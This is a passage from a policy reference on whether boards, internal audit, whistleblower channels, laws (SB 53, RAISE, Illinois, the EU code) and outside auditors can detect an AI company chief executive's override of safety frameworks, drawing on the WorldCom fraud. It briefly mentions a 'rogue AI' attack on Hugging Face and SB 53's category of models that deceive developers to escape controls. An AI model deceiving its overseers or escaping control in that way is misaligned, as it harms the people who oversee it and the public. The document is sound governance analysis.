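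The timing is less helpful. Reviewers may wait up to a week for the report and then have 30 days to comment, so the trustees could wait 37 days for an independent opinion on a decision the chief executive has already made. Having outside reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report would help the trust more than another briefing. Anthropic says it will try to work towards this and may later require it.

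The policy gives the trustees no staff. Outside reviewers partly make up for this, but a review every few months cannot replace an analyst who reads the test results each week.

Except in the marginal-risk cases that need its approval, the trust's main way to stop a release is to appoint directors who are willing to block it. Appointing directors is slow, so trustees who objected to a release only days away would have to persuade the existing board to intervene. There is no public testimony like Kolter's about what the trustees have done with their powers, so outsiders know very little about how the trust operates, though they know a good deal about its design.

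**Safety from removal.** According to Fortune, the trust's power has no end date, but shareholders or the company can change it by amendment. Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. If a rule of this kind still applies and the founders' special share counts towards the supermajority, the other shareholders, who have only 49.9 percent of the vote between them, could not amend the trust without the founders. If the threshold were 75 percent, for example, the founders would need another 24.9 points, or about half of the remaining votes.

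The arrangement protects the trust much better from impatient investors than from the founders, one of whom is the chief executive. How far Amodei could exploit that weakness depends on how the seven founders vote. A serious quarrel between the trust and a united group of founders would resemble OpenAI's in 2023, with staff and investors deciding whom to follow. The trust's formal powers might last longer than five days, because nobody can remove it overnight.

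### Companies with a controlling owner

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no outside trust or nonprofit above them.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes. Alphabet's executives and board can overrule DeepMind's leaders, which is a check on the head of the laboratory. But they are also responsible for Google's sales, so they are as likely to press for a release as to delay one. Olson (2021) reported in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* that DeepMind's leaders had sought more independence and spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure before Google ended the talks.

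At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls a majority of the votes. Directors can question him, but he can vote them out at the next annual meeting. xAI is in a similar position because SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs and controls, bought it in February 2026.

A controlling owner who worried about AI risk could restrain a laboratory faster than any committee. But nobody could force the owner to do so, and other directors who tried would have little protection. American stock exchanges let controlled companies operate without a mostly independent board. They still require these companies to have an independent audit committee for their accounts, but no equivalent committee for decisions about releasing a dangerous model.

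## Do internal audit and staff reporting bring override to light?

Directors cannot stop an override they do not know about. Employees are usually the most likely to know, because an executive can rarely carry out an override alone. Someone has to make the false entry or change the test result, and others have to change their own records to match.

The same employees have reasons to keep quiet. The order comes from a person who can dismiss them, and it may look legitimate. Each may see only part of what is happening and assume that someone senior can explain the rest. An employee who obeyed the first order also has to admit that to report a second one. WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, is an example of how long such silence can last and what it took to end it.

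### WorldCom: operating costs recorded as assets

WorldCom made more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and 2002. In *Report of Investigation*, Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003) reconstructed the fraud for the company's board, which they had joined after it was exposed. They could not interview the main executives, so they relied on documents and other staff.

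The company's largest expense was line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data across its own and other companies' networks. Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive, kept promising investors rapid growth. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, held published line costs at about 42 percent of revenue, although the true figure was typically above 50 percent. His staff did this in 1999 and 2000 by releasing about $3.3 billion from reserves, mostly without good reason. By the end of 2000 the reserves had almost run out.

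A manager had suggested another method that July, which was to treat the cost of unused network capacity as an asset. A company deducts an operating cost from its profit immediately but spreads the cost of an asset over several years, so recording the cost as an asset raises this year's profit. David Myers, the controller, and Buford Yates, the head of general accounting, rejected the idea because they found no support for it in accounting rules. Nine months later the company did it anyway, at Sullivan's direction. In the second quarter of 2001 it moved $560 million of line costs into asset accounts, which turned a pre-tax loss of $401 million into a reported profit of $159 million.

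The entries were easy to make but could not be hidden from staff. After General Accounting made them, Property Accounting had to list assets that did not exist, and Capital Reporting had to include spending that nobody had authorised.

| Quarter | Costs moved ($ million) | How staff responded |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2001 | 544 | A manager made the entries without concern, having often booked more than $500 million with no detailed support |
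| Second, 2001 | 560 | An analyst traced the new assets back to line costs; a manager in Capital Reporting decided the accounting was wrong and started looking for another job |
| Third, 2001 | 743 | Staff had come to expect the adjustment, and Myers passed on the amount on a Post-it note |
| Fourth, 2001 | 841 | Property Accounting left the entry to General Accounting because nobody was comfortable making it; the manager in Capital Reporting refused to adjust his report |
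| First, 2002 | 818 | Two department directors refused to involve their staff, but an accountant made the entries two weeks later |

Each time someone refused, the work went to someone else. Even Yates was uneasy by the end and emailed Myers, "Where do I sign my confession?" But nobody in these departments took the matter to the board or a regulator.

Many employees told the investigators they had feared for their jobs, especially in Mississippi, where WorldCom was one of the largest and best-paying employers. The director who adjusted the spending reports thought losing his job would endanger his immigration status. Others trusted Sullivan's reputation and assumed he had found a loophole. Employees also had little encouragement to use the official channels. Beresford and colleagues learned of only two complaints to human resources about unethical accounting. The company acted on neither,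 and both employees left soon afterwards.

### How WorldCom's internal auditors found the entries

Internal auditors check an organisation's controls and should be independent of the managers they examine. WorldCom's internal auditors reported mostly to Sullivan, so employees saw no point in complaining to them about him. In July 2001 Myers told the employee in charge of the accounting system's security to keep the auditors out of the area that showed head-office adjustments, and the employee complied.

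The auditors nearly found the fraud later that year. While reviewing capital spending, they received a chart that attributed $2.3 billion, about a third of the nine-month total, to "Corporate". Glyn Smith, an audit manager, asked which projects this covered. Someone then revised the chart, and the auditors' final report showed only $174 million, with a footnote that this excluded line costs and some other items. The auditors did not pursue the matter. Their work at the time concerned operations, and one employee said they had also wanted to avoid digging in Sullivan's "backyard".

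Ebbers resigned in April 2002. In late May Cynthia Cooper, the head of Internal Audit, brought forward a follow-up audit of capital spending, and on 29 May her team first heard the term "prepaid capacity", the label on the false entries. Gene Morse, one of her managers, gained access to the journal system and soon found the entries because they were very large, round sums.

Sullivan asked Cooper to delay the audit until the third quarter so that management could "clean up" some items first. He had planned to include the false assets in a large restructuring charge, which might have hidden them permanently. Cooper's team carried on. She had already told two people outside Sullivan's control: Max Bobbitt, who chaired the board's audit committee, and Farrell Malone of KPMG, which had just replaced Arthur Andersen as the outside auditor. Both encouraged her to continue.

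On 17 June Cooper and Smith questioned an accountant who had made one of the entries, then Yates, then Myers. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any. Three days later Sullivan asked Bobbitt for more time before the audit committee heard about the entries, and Bobbitt refused. The committee met that day and gave Sullivan until the following Monday to justify the accounting. KPMG rejected his arguments, and Andersen withdrew its opinion on the 2001 accounts. WorldCom fired Sullivan, obtained Myers's resignation and announced the false entries on 25 June, less than four weeks after the auditors first heard of prepaid capacity.

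Taking the matter to the audit committee was decisive because Sullivan could delay or intimidate anyone below him but could not overrule the committee. The directors also needed KPMG's advice, because some who had no accounting training found Sullivan's explanation reasonable. The committee already had the power to act, but it had met for as little as three to five hours a year and did not use that power until someone brought it a specific problem.

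WorldCom is weaker evidence about what happens when internal audit investigates a sitting chief executive. Ebbers, whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2005, had already left when Cooper's team found the entries. His board had deferred to him for years and had authorised more than $400 million in loans and guarantees to help with his personal debts. If he had still been in charge, Bobbitt might have found it much harder to refuse a delay.

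### How often tips expose fraud

Organisations discover fraud most often through tips. In the ACFE's 2026 survey of 2,402 cases, tips exposed 43 percent of frauds and internal audit exposed 15 percent. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, so employee tips exposed about 24 percent of all frauds (0.43 × 0.55). The median fraud lasted 11 months at organisations with a formal reporting channel and 17 months at those without, although organisations with a channel may also have better controls in other ways.

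Executives did not commit most of these frauds, so the figures may not apply to override. Among whistleblowers who approached a person instead of using a formal channel, 32 percent went first to their direct supervisor. Telling a supervisor makes sense if a colleague is stealing stock, but at WorldCom supervisors often passed on the orders themselves.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined a more relevant group of cases, 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and identified who had exposed each one. Employees exposed about 17 percent, journalists and industry regulators about 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. Employees therefore help expose even large corporate frauds, but no single group can be relied on to do so. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 percent said that after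 they spoke up, their employer fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), from a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, gives similar reasons for caution. It cites SEC figures showing that 75 percent of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95 percent of those in documented retaliation cases. The second figure shows that an internal channel can expose the people who use it to retaliation. It does not prove that reporting internally is more dangerous than going straight to a regulator, because most people report internally first.

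All of these studies begin with frauds that somebody discovered. They cannot show how many employees knew about an override and never spoke.

### How internal audit could work in an AI company

An internal audit team can investigate without waiting for a complaint. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the team's possible work into three levels. Auditors could examine the model itself, for example by checking whether tests for dangerous capabilities are valid. They could also examine the systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring, or governance, which includes release approvals, the escalation of concerns and controls over management override.

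Governance audits would be the most direct check on executives. Gomez and colleagues also rate them the cheapest and least disruptive of the three. The audits' findings stay current the longest because decision-making structures change less often than models do. A governance audit could establish that the required people approved a release, but the auditors would also need to examine the technical evidence to establish that those people understood the risk.

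The head of internal audit would propose an audit plan based on the company's main risks, and the board would approve it. For internal audit to work when the CEO is the subject, the board would also need to control the audit head's appointment, pay and dismissal. A formal reporting line to the board would offer little protection if the CEO could still cut the audit team's budget.

**Access.** Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information: governance documents, descriptions of procedures, operational evidence such as interviews and incident records, and technical evidence such as logs and code. Broader access makes an audit more reliable but increases the risk of a leak. A company could reduce that risk by giving auditors different levels of clearance, having them work in a secure environment or limiting how long they have access. It could also pair an internal head of audit with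 outside specialists, who would bring scarce expertise and some independence.

The WorldCom case shows why auditors need both access and expertise. When a director in the operations group got full access to the accounting system in 2002, he found the false entries within minutes, but he did not know enough about prepaid capacity to recognise that the accounting was improper.

Frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, so an annual audit could come three releases too late. Continuous auditing would add automatic checks between full reviews. For example, software could compare the time of each approval with the time the model went live and alert the auditors if the release came first. This check would work even against a CEO, provided the CEO could not edit the logs or redirect the alerts.

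Gomez and colleagues propose a design but do not test whether it would catch an override. Internal audit is also rare among AI developers, as SaferAI's scores showed. At most developers, an override would probably be discovered only if an employee reported it.

### Anthropic's reporting channels

Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own names. It promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the person who reported. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. It must also be told promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Employees' contracts must not stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

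Anthropic has improved its arrangements for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). According to AIWI, the policy Anthropic published in December 2025 sent these complaints to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. At least one recipient must now be a board member, although the rule does not exclude directors who are also executives.

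Anthropic's scaling policy has no equivalent rule for complaints about the CEO. An employee could complain to the RSO, who makes the main risk decisions jointly with the CEO, or to another executive, who may also answer to the CEO. The board would hear about the complaint in the next quarterly update, up to three months later. The policy does not specify who would investigate. The simplest remedy would be to send any complaint about the CEO automatically to an independent director or to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

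The channel is also limited to noncompliance, and a CEO who uses discretion the policy grants has complied with it, even if the motive was improper. An employee may be unsure whether a decision was a breach or a permitted use of discretion. In February 2026 Anthropic gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, and it published the revised reporting policy the next month. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* also list a general forum for safety concerns and an emergency alert system, but describe only the channel for breaches as anonymous.

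Sharing unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees gives Anthropic more potential witnesses. Suppose each reader who noticed a misleading claim had a 1 percent chance of reporting it (an invented figure). If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would speak up would be about 18 percent with 20 such readers and 87 percent with 200. But WorldCom's staff did not decide independently, because they shared the same fears and took reassurance from one another's silence. Wide circulation therefore helps most if readers also have a safe way to reach someone above the CEO. It also exposes only what is in the report, and a CEO could keep a damaging test result out of it.

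### OpenAI's hotline and its Preparedness team

OpenAI's board announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024, after the review of Sam Altman's removal. That October, the company published its Raising Concerns Policy, which AIWI links to the scandals OpenAI faced that year. None of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published a full policy by December 2025.

The Preparedness Framework directs staff who suspect a breach to the Raising Concerns Policy, but does not name a separate recipient for complaints about the CEO. The hotline would pass the test only if directors received those complaints without management screening them first. Even then, an employee who reported that Altman had approved a model without consulting the Safety Advisory Group would not be reporting a breach, because the framework allows him to do so. The employee would need evidence of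 an improper motive, such as a message showing that Altman expected the group to object.

Staff also judge a reporting channel by what happens to colleagues, so OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in October may discourage people from using the hotline as well as from talking to directors.

Specialists who assess severe risks may be the people best placed to notice a problem. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this on 18 August. It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain.

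Detecting override depends on whether anyone still sees all the evidence about a model and can compare it with the final decision. WorldCom's employees described the company as a set of isolated "silos", and senior managers could answer awkward questions by saying the matter was resolved at the level of the whole company. Spreading OpenAI's specialists across several teams could have the same effect, though a common manager would reduce the danger.

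Even an intact Preparedness team would not have been an independent check on Altman. It worked for management, and OpenAI had reassigned its first head in 2024. Its members could have discovered that a decision contradicted their tests, but they would still have needed a way to tell the board without going through Altman.

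## Can law and outside review reach decisions made at the top?

An employee whose concerns are blocked by the chief executive may still be able to report them to a regulator. Regulators and outside auditors can also investigate directly if the law gives them access. Accountants have more than twenty years of experience with this kind of outside review, while the first American law on frontier AI took effect only in January 2026.

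### What Sarbanes-Oxley requires of executives

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act about a month after WorldCom announced its false entries. The Act requires companies to assess their controls and makes the chief executive and chief financial officer personally responsible for the accounts. Under Section 302, both must sign every quarterly and annual report. They certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood, that they have evaluated the company's controls, and that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about any fraud involving managers, however small.

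Under Section 906, an executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million if the executive acted wilfully.

Certification makes it harder for a chief executive to blame the finance department, but prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew. At HealthSouth, former finance chief Weston Smith pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification. Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive tried under the certification rule, and the jury acquitted him.

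Researchers disagree more about why accounts improved after 2002 than about whether they did. In *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies and concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that the evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act caused the improvement was weak. The certification rule applied to every public company at once, so researchers had no similar group of exempt companies for comparison. Arthur Andersen's collapse and the new audit regulator could also have made executives more careful.

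The audit of controls is easier to study because the smallest companies, those below a $75 million cut-off, did not have to comply at first. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and just below the cut-off. Compliance made reported earnings more conservative, but its costs reduced the market value of small companies.

Some managers may have kept manipulating earnings by other means after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found less manipulation of accounting estimates after the Act but more manipulation through business decisions, such as cutting spending to reach a profit target. An AI executive who could no longer ignore a failed safety test might similarly arrange for fewer tests.

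Control audits also miss many weaknesses. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) examined companies that later corrected their accounts because of weak controls, and found that only a minority had reported the weaknesses at the time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act probably made company accounts more reliable, but nobody has shown how much override by senior managers it prevented.

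### California's SB 53, step by step

SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a developer to do the following:

1. Write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal governance.
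2. Publish a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them.
3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months.
4. Review the framework at least once a year and, after any material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
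5. Report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them.
6. Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk or whether it follows its framework. The ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The smallest companies covered by the main duties have revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

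Under SB 53, the penalty falls on the company. The law has no equivalent of section 302, so no executive has to certify that the company followed its framework or disclosed every departure from it. The law also lets the company choose who makes decisions, so a framework that gives every final decision to the chief executive can comply.

SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous reporting channel and to share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. Developers may withhold a report from an officer or director it accuses, but the law does not require them to. Employees can also go straight to the Attorney General. If an employee shows that a report contributed to retaliation, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway.

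These protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, and amendments removed contractors from the bill. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company broke the law or that it poses a specific and substantial danger. The second ground matters for override because a chief executive can create such a danger while using a power the framework grants.

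### Amending the document that the law enforces

A company can change a rule in its framework that it finds inconvenient. Suppose the framework requires two weeks of outside testing before release, and the chief executive wants to launch on 1 March without that testing. The company could delete the requirement on 28 February, launch the next day, and wait until 30 March to publish the new text and its reasons. Until then, the public would still see the old requirement.

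SB 53 does not clearly forbid a company from following a revised safety framework before publishing it. A court might hold the company to the old version until it published the new one, since the duties to publish and comply appear in the same sentence. But the law does not require outside approval of the change, and it sets no standard for a good justification. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter and commits the company to publishing changes by the day they take effect.

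A company can't escape every consequence of breaking its framework by amending it. If it broke the framework in February, rewriting it in March does not undo the breach. The company must also give a public reason for the change, and if executives invent that reason, it may itself be a misleading statement. The law therefore makes it harder to depart from a rule secretly than to abandon it openly.

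Legislators had reasons to leave developers this freedom. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench bad policy while delay leaves the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and gives government bodies a role in checking the companies' claims about them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law includes no systematic way to check these claims. Enforcement then depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

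An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the delay was meant to give a young auditing industry time to grow. Amendments removed the audit requirement, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature.

### The legal effect of OpenAI's two documents

A company can also limit its legal exposure by choosing which promises to put in its legally required framework. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as the one that SB 53 requires. Its broader Preparedness Framework remains voluntary, so breaking it does not by itself breach the required framework.

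OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. In the legal document, OpenAI writes that the framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks, so it may use different definitions and does not depend on legal computing thresholds.

Keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from legal compliance documents can encourage a company to be more ambitious. If every sentence in the policy could lead to a fine, lawyers would have good reason to remove promises that are difficult to keep. Anthropic also keeps the two separate, as it explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

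Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and says it casts doubt on the promises OpenAI left out. These include the instruction to stop developing a model at the Critical level, the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards, and the wider coverage of models used inside the company. It also contrasts the Preparedness Framework's commitment to outside testing with the Frontier Governance Framework's statement that OpenAI "may solicit" outside input.

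The criticism is weakest on outside testing, where the Preparedness Framework's commitment was already conditional, and strongest on the requirement to halt work. If OpenAI failed to stop work on Astra when the Preparedness Framework required it, it would probably not breach the Frontier Governance Framework, which is the document California enforces. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex also relied on the Preparedness Framework, three months before the Frontier Governance Framework existed. Anyone making a similar complaint now would first have to show that the Frontier Governance Framework includes the safeguard in question.

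The Preparedness Framework still has some legal force through the ban on misleading statements, which covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk. If OpenAI announced that it had followed the framework when its executives knew it had not, the Attorney General could sue over the announcement, so the company would face less legal risk by saying nothing.

The Attorney General could also argue that the legal document incorporates part of the voluntary Preparedness Framework, because it refers readers to the framework's Appendix B for details of who approves deployments. That argument would help little against an override, since Appendix B gives the chief executive the final decision.

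### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles California's SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register with the state and publish a framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

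According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), California, New York and Illinois all require developers to comply with their own safety frameworks. New York allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, but its law lacks California's whistleblower protections, so the authorities are less likely to learn of an override.

New York is still building the capacity to enforce the RAISE Act. In September, Spangler (2026) reported the state AI oversight office's first full-time hire in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. EconoTimes (2026) reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit on 17 November.

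Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit. The framework and audit duties both begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must report on the developer's compliance and assess its internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given its senior safety staff real power. This requirement comes closer than any other in American AI law to a review of management override.

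An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would have required auditors to describe material deviations and the reasons for them. It would have barred payment that depends on the audit's results. But it would have let the company choose its auditor, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley gives that choice to the audit committee so that managers cannot replace an auditor who questions them. DLA Piper notes that the enacted law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted audit report.

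The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter is more specific about responsibility than the American laws. Signatories must say who oversees, manages and monitors systemic risk, and who provides assurance that the process works. At least once a year, they must also assess whether they have followed their own framework, record any failures and the reasons for them, and give the assessment to the European AI Office. OpenAI promises in its legal document to write and carry out a remediation plan if it finds such a failure, but it makes this promise only in relation to the European code.

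A company has to find its own failures before it can report them, so the yearly assessment would catch an honest mistake more readily than an override executives had hidden. The AI Office has stronger tools when it suspects a problem. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and evaluate a model directly, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

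### Enforcement so far

SB 53's reporting rules seem not to have covered the first serious incident after the law took effect, the attack on Hugging Face. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported this gap and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the gap a mistake. The law counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that caused actual harm.

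California's SB 53 has a category for models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, even if no one is injured. The category excludes tests designed to produce that behaviour and requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it in August, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

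California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said on 30 September that his office was looking at the incident and called the subject a top priority (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). He does not appear to have filed a case under SB 53 by early December, nor does the European Commission appear to have fined a frontier developer under its new powers. New York's law has not taken effect, and Illinois's audits are more than a year away. Nobody yet knows how a court would treat a chief executive's use of a discretionary clause.

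An investigation could matter more than the fine. California's Attorney General can subpoena testimony and documents, including the internal messages that outsiders have lacked in every disputed case so far. But the office needs some reason to open an investigation.

### What a reviewer would need to find an unrecorded override

Suppose a chief executive phones the head of testing the night before a launch and says a failed safety test must not delay it. The head of testing runs the test again with easier settings, and the model passes. The final report includes only the second result, everyone signs the usual forms, and no document records the chief executive's order.

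A reviewer who checked the forms would find every step complete. The best lead would be in the computing logs. If they showed fourteen test runs and the report described only thirteen, the reviewer could ask what happened to the missing run, who changed the settings and when. But the reviewer could not learn about the phone call from the logs alone. Someone who knew about it would have to tell the reviewer, preferably in a private interview.

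Anthropic's yearly third-party review focuses on procedural compliance, "not substantive outcomes". This makes the review manageable, and it would catch a missing approval or a late report. It would probably miss the rerun test, because the procedure appears complete and the fault is in the evidence. Anthropic does not specify which records the reviewer may see, and it does not promise to publish the findings.

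Separate reviewers examine the substance of Anthropic's Risk Reports. They receive every section with almost no redactions and can ask follow-up questions. But they start from a report that the company wrote, so they would find it hard to notice an omitted test.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes audits based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". It defines four assurance levels, from an audit of limited duration to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Only the upper end is suited to detecting an override that an executive hides, because an auditor at the lower end has to trust at least some of the company's evidence.

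American legislators are considering other ways to organise such audits. DLA Piper describes a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license and oversee the verification organisations that developers hire. Virginia has told officials to study a similar system. A licence could make an auditor less dependent on its client's approval, but it would not help much unless the auditor also had access to the right records.

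| Outside reviewer | Access under current or proposed terms | What finding the altered test would take |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's yearly compliance reviewer | Not specified | Complete test logs, approval times and private interviews |
| Anthropic's Risk Report reviewers | The report, almost unredacted, and answers to questions | The raw results, including runs left out of the report |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Agreement that executives' messages and full logs are necessary |
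| European AI Office | The company's yearly assessment; power to demand documents and test models | A reason to request particular logs and messages |
| California's Attorney General | Incident reports and staff complaints; power to subpoena | A tip, or another ground for suspicion |
| Frontier AI auditor at the highest assurance level | Continuous access to non-public information | Logs that executives cannot edit, and staff who can speak freely |

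### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Continuous access is easier if the reviewers work inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei outlined legislation that would put evaluators inside frontier laboratories, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Large developers could afford to comply more easily than new competitors could, although a law could exempt small companies, as SB 53 does from its main duties.

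An on-site evaluator might see a test fail and then notice that the final report left it out. Staff could also tell the evaluator about a troubling instruction without filing a formal complaint. But an evaluator with access only to the model would learn about its abilities, not about an override the chief executive ordered by phone. To detect that override, the evaluator would need read-only access to the full test and release logs, the chance to talk privately with staff, and the right to request executives' messages. The evaluator would also need a way to warn the board or a regulator without the chief executive's permission.

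Bank supervision suggests that working on site does not ensure that reviewers see what they need. American bank examiners were working inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when one of its trading portfolios lost more than $6 billion. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013), in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, found that the bank had withheld data on the portfolio's performance from the examiners and misinformed them about its size. The examiners had legal authority that OpenAI's invited assessors lack, but still depended on the bank's managers for much of the information they saw.

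A law could reduce that dependence by requiring developers to send test and release logs automatically to a system that their executives cannot edit. It could also bar a company from removing an evaluator without a regulator's consent. An executive could still give an improper order by phone, but staff would find it much harder to carry out without leaving a record.

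## How to grade leadership discretion, with a worked example

An evaluator with full access to a developer's logs would still have to decide how much a leader's power to depart from the safety framework should count against the company. Existing rubrics give little help because they either omit that power or hide it by averaging its score with others. The method below is this reference's synthesis of the accounting and AI evidence. No auditor, developer or grader has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether its grades predict how companies behave.

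### Why averaging hides the problem

COSO defines a major deficiency as one that severely reduces the likelihood that an organisation will meet its objectives. A single major deficiency makes the whole control system ineffective, however strong the other parts are, so accountants do not average the parts. For example, excellent testing would not make up for a board that never questions the chief executive.

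The PCAOB has a similar rule in AS 2201. A material weakness is a deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will miss a material misstatement. If there is even one, the auditor cannot call the controls effective. Any fraud by senior management indicates a material weakness, even if the amount is trivial. Suppose the finance director of a company with $2 billion in revenue claims $3,000 in false travel expenses. The amount is too small to affect the accounts materially, but the same person supervises the controls and certifies the results. The auditor still has to judge how serious the weakness is, but cannot dismiss the fraud because it was small.

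An example with invented numbers shows why the same reasoning applies to AI safety frameworks. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that leaders will override a framework, and the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent if they follow it and 2 percent if they override it.

| Case | Calculation | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 2% | 0.29% |
| Halve the risk when leaders follow the framework | 0.90 × 0.05% + 0.10 × 2% | 0.245% |
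| Halve the chance of override | 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% | 0.195% |

Halving the chance of override reduces the total risk about twice as much as halving the risk under the framework. Even a framework that carried no risk when leaders followed it would leave a total risk of 0.2 percent.

The result depends on how likely an override is. With these two levels of risk, halving the chance of override helps more only if that chance is above 5 percent. If it were 2 percent, improving the framework would reduce the total risk to 0.089 percent, while halving the chance of override would reduce it to 0.119 percent.

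A grader should therefore estimate the chance of override for the moments when leaders have a strong reason to break a commitment. Suppose a company makes 20 release decisions. Following the framework has no downside in 18 of them but would delay an important launch in the other two, and the leaders override it in one of those two. The override rate is 5 percent overall but 50 percent when the framework would delay an important launch. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the 18 easy decisions provide almost no evidence about the next hard one. Hard decisions may also carry the most risk, because a much more capable model is both more dangerous and more profitable to release early.

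### Eight questions

The grader examines one power at a time, such as a waiver or a marginal-risk clause, and considers only departures that loosen safeguards, so a chief executive's power to stop a release without anyone else's approval should not lower the grade. Outsiders can rarely establish a leader's purpose, so the grader asks about the power and the checks on it.

The order matters because some answers limit the value of others. For example, a board's power to reverse a decision is of little use if nobody has to tell the board about the decision.

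| Question | Strong | Partial | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can depart from the commitment? | People in named roles | A person in a named role, or an unnamed delegate | The rules do not specify |
| Can that person act alone? | No, someone outside management must agree first | No, but the only other person who must agree is an executive | Yes |
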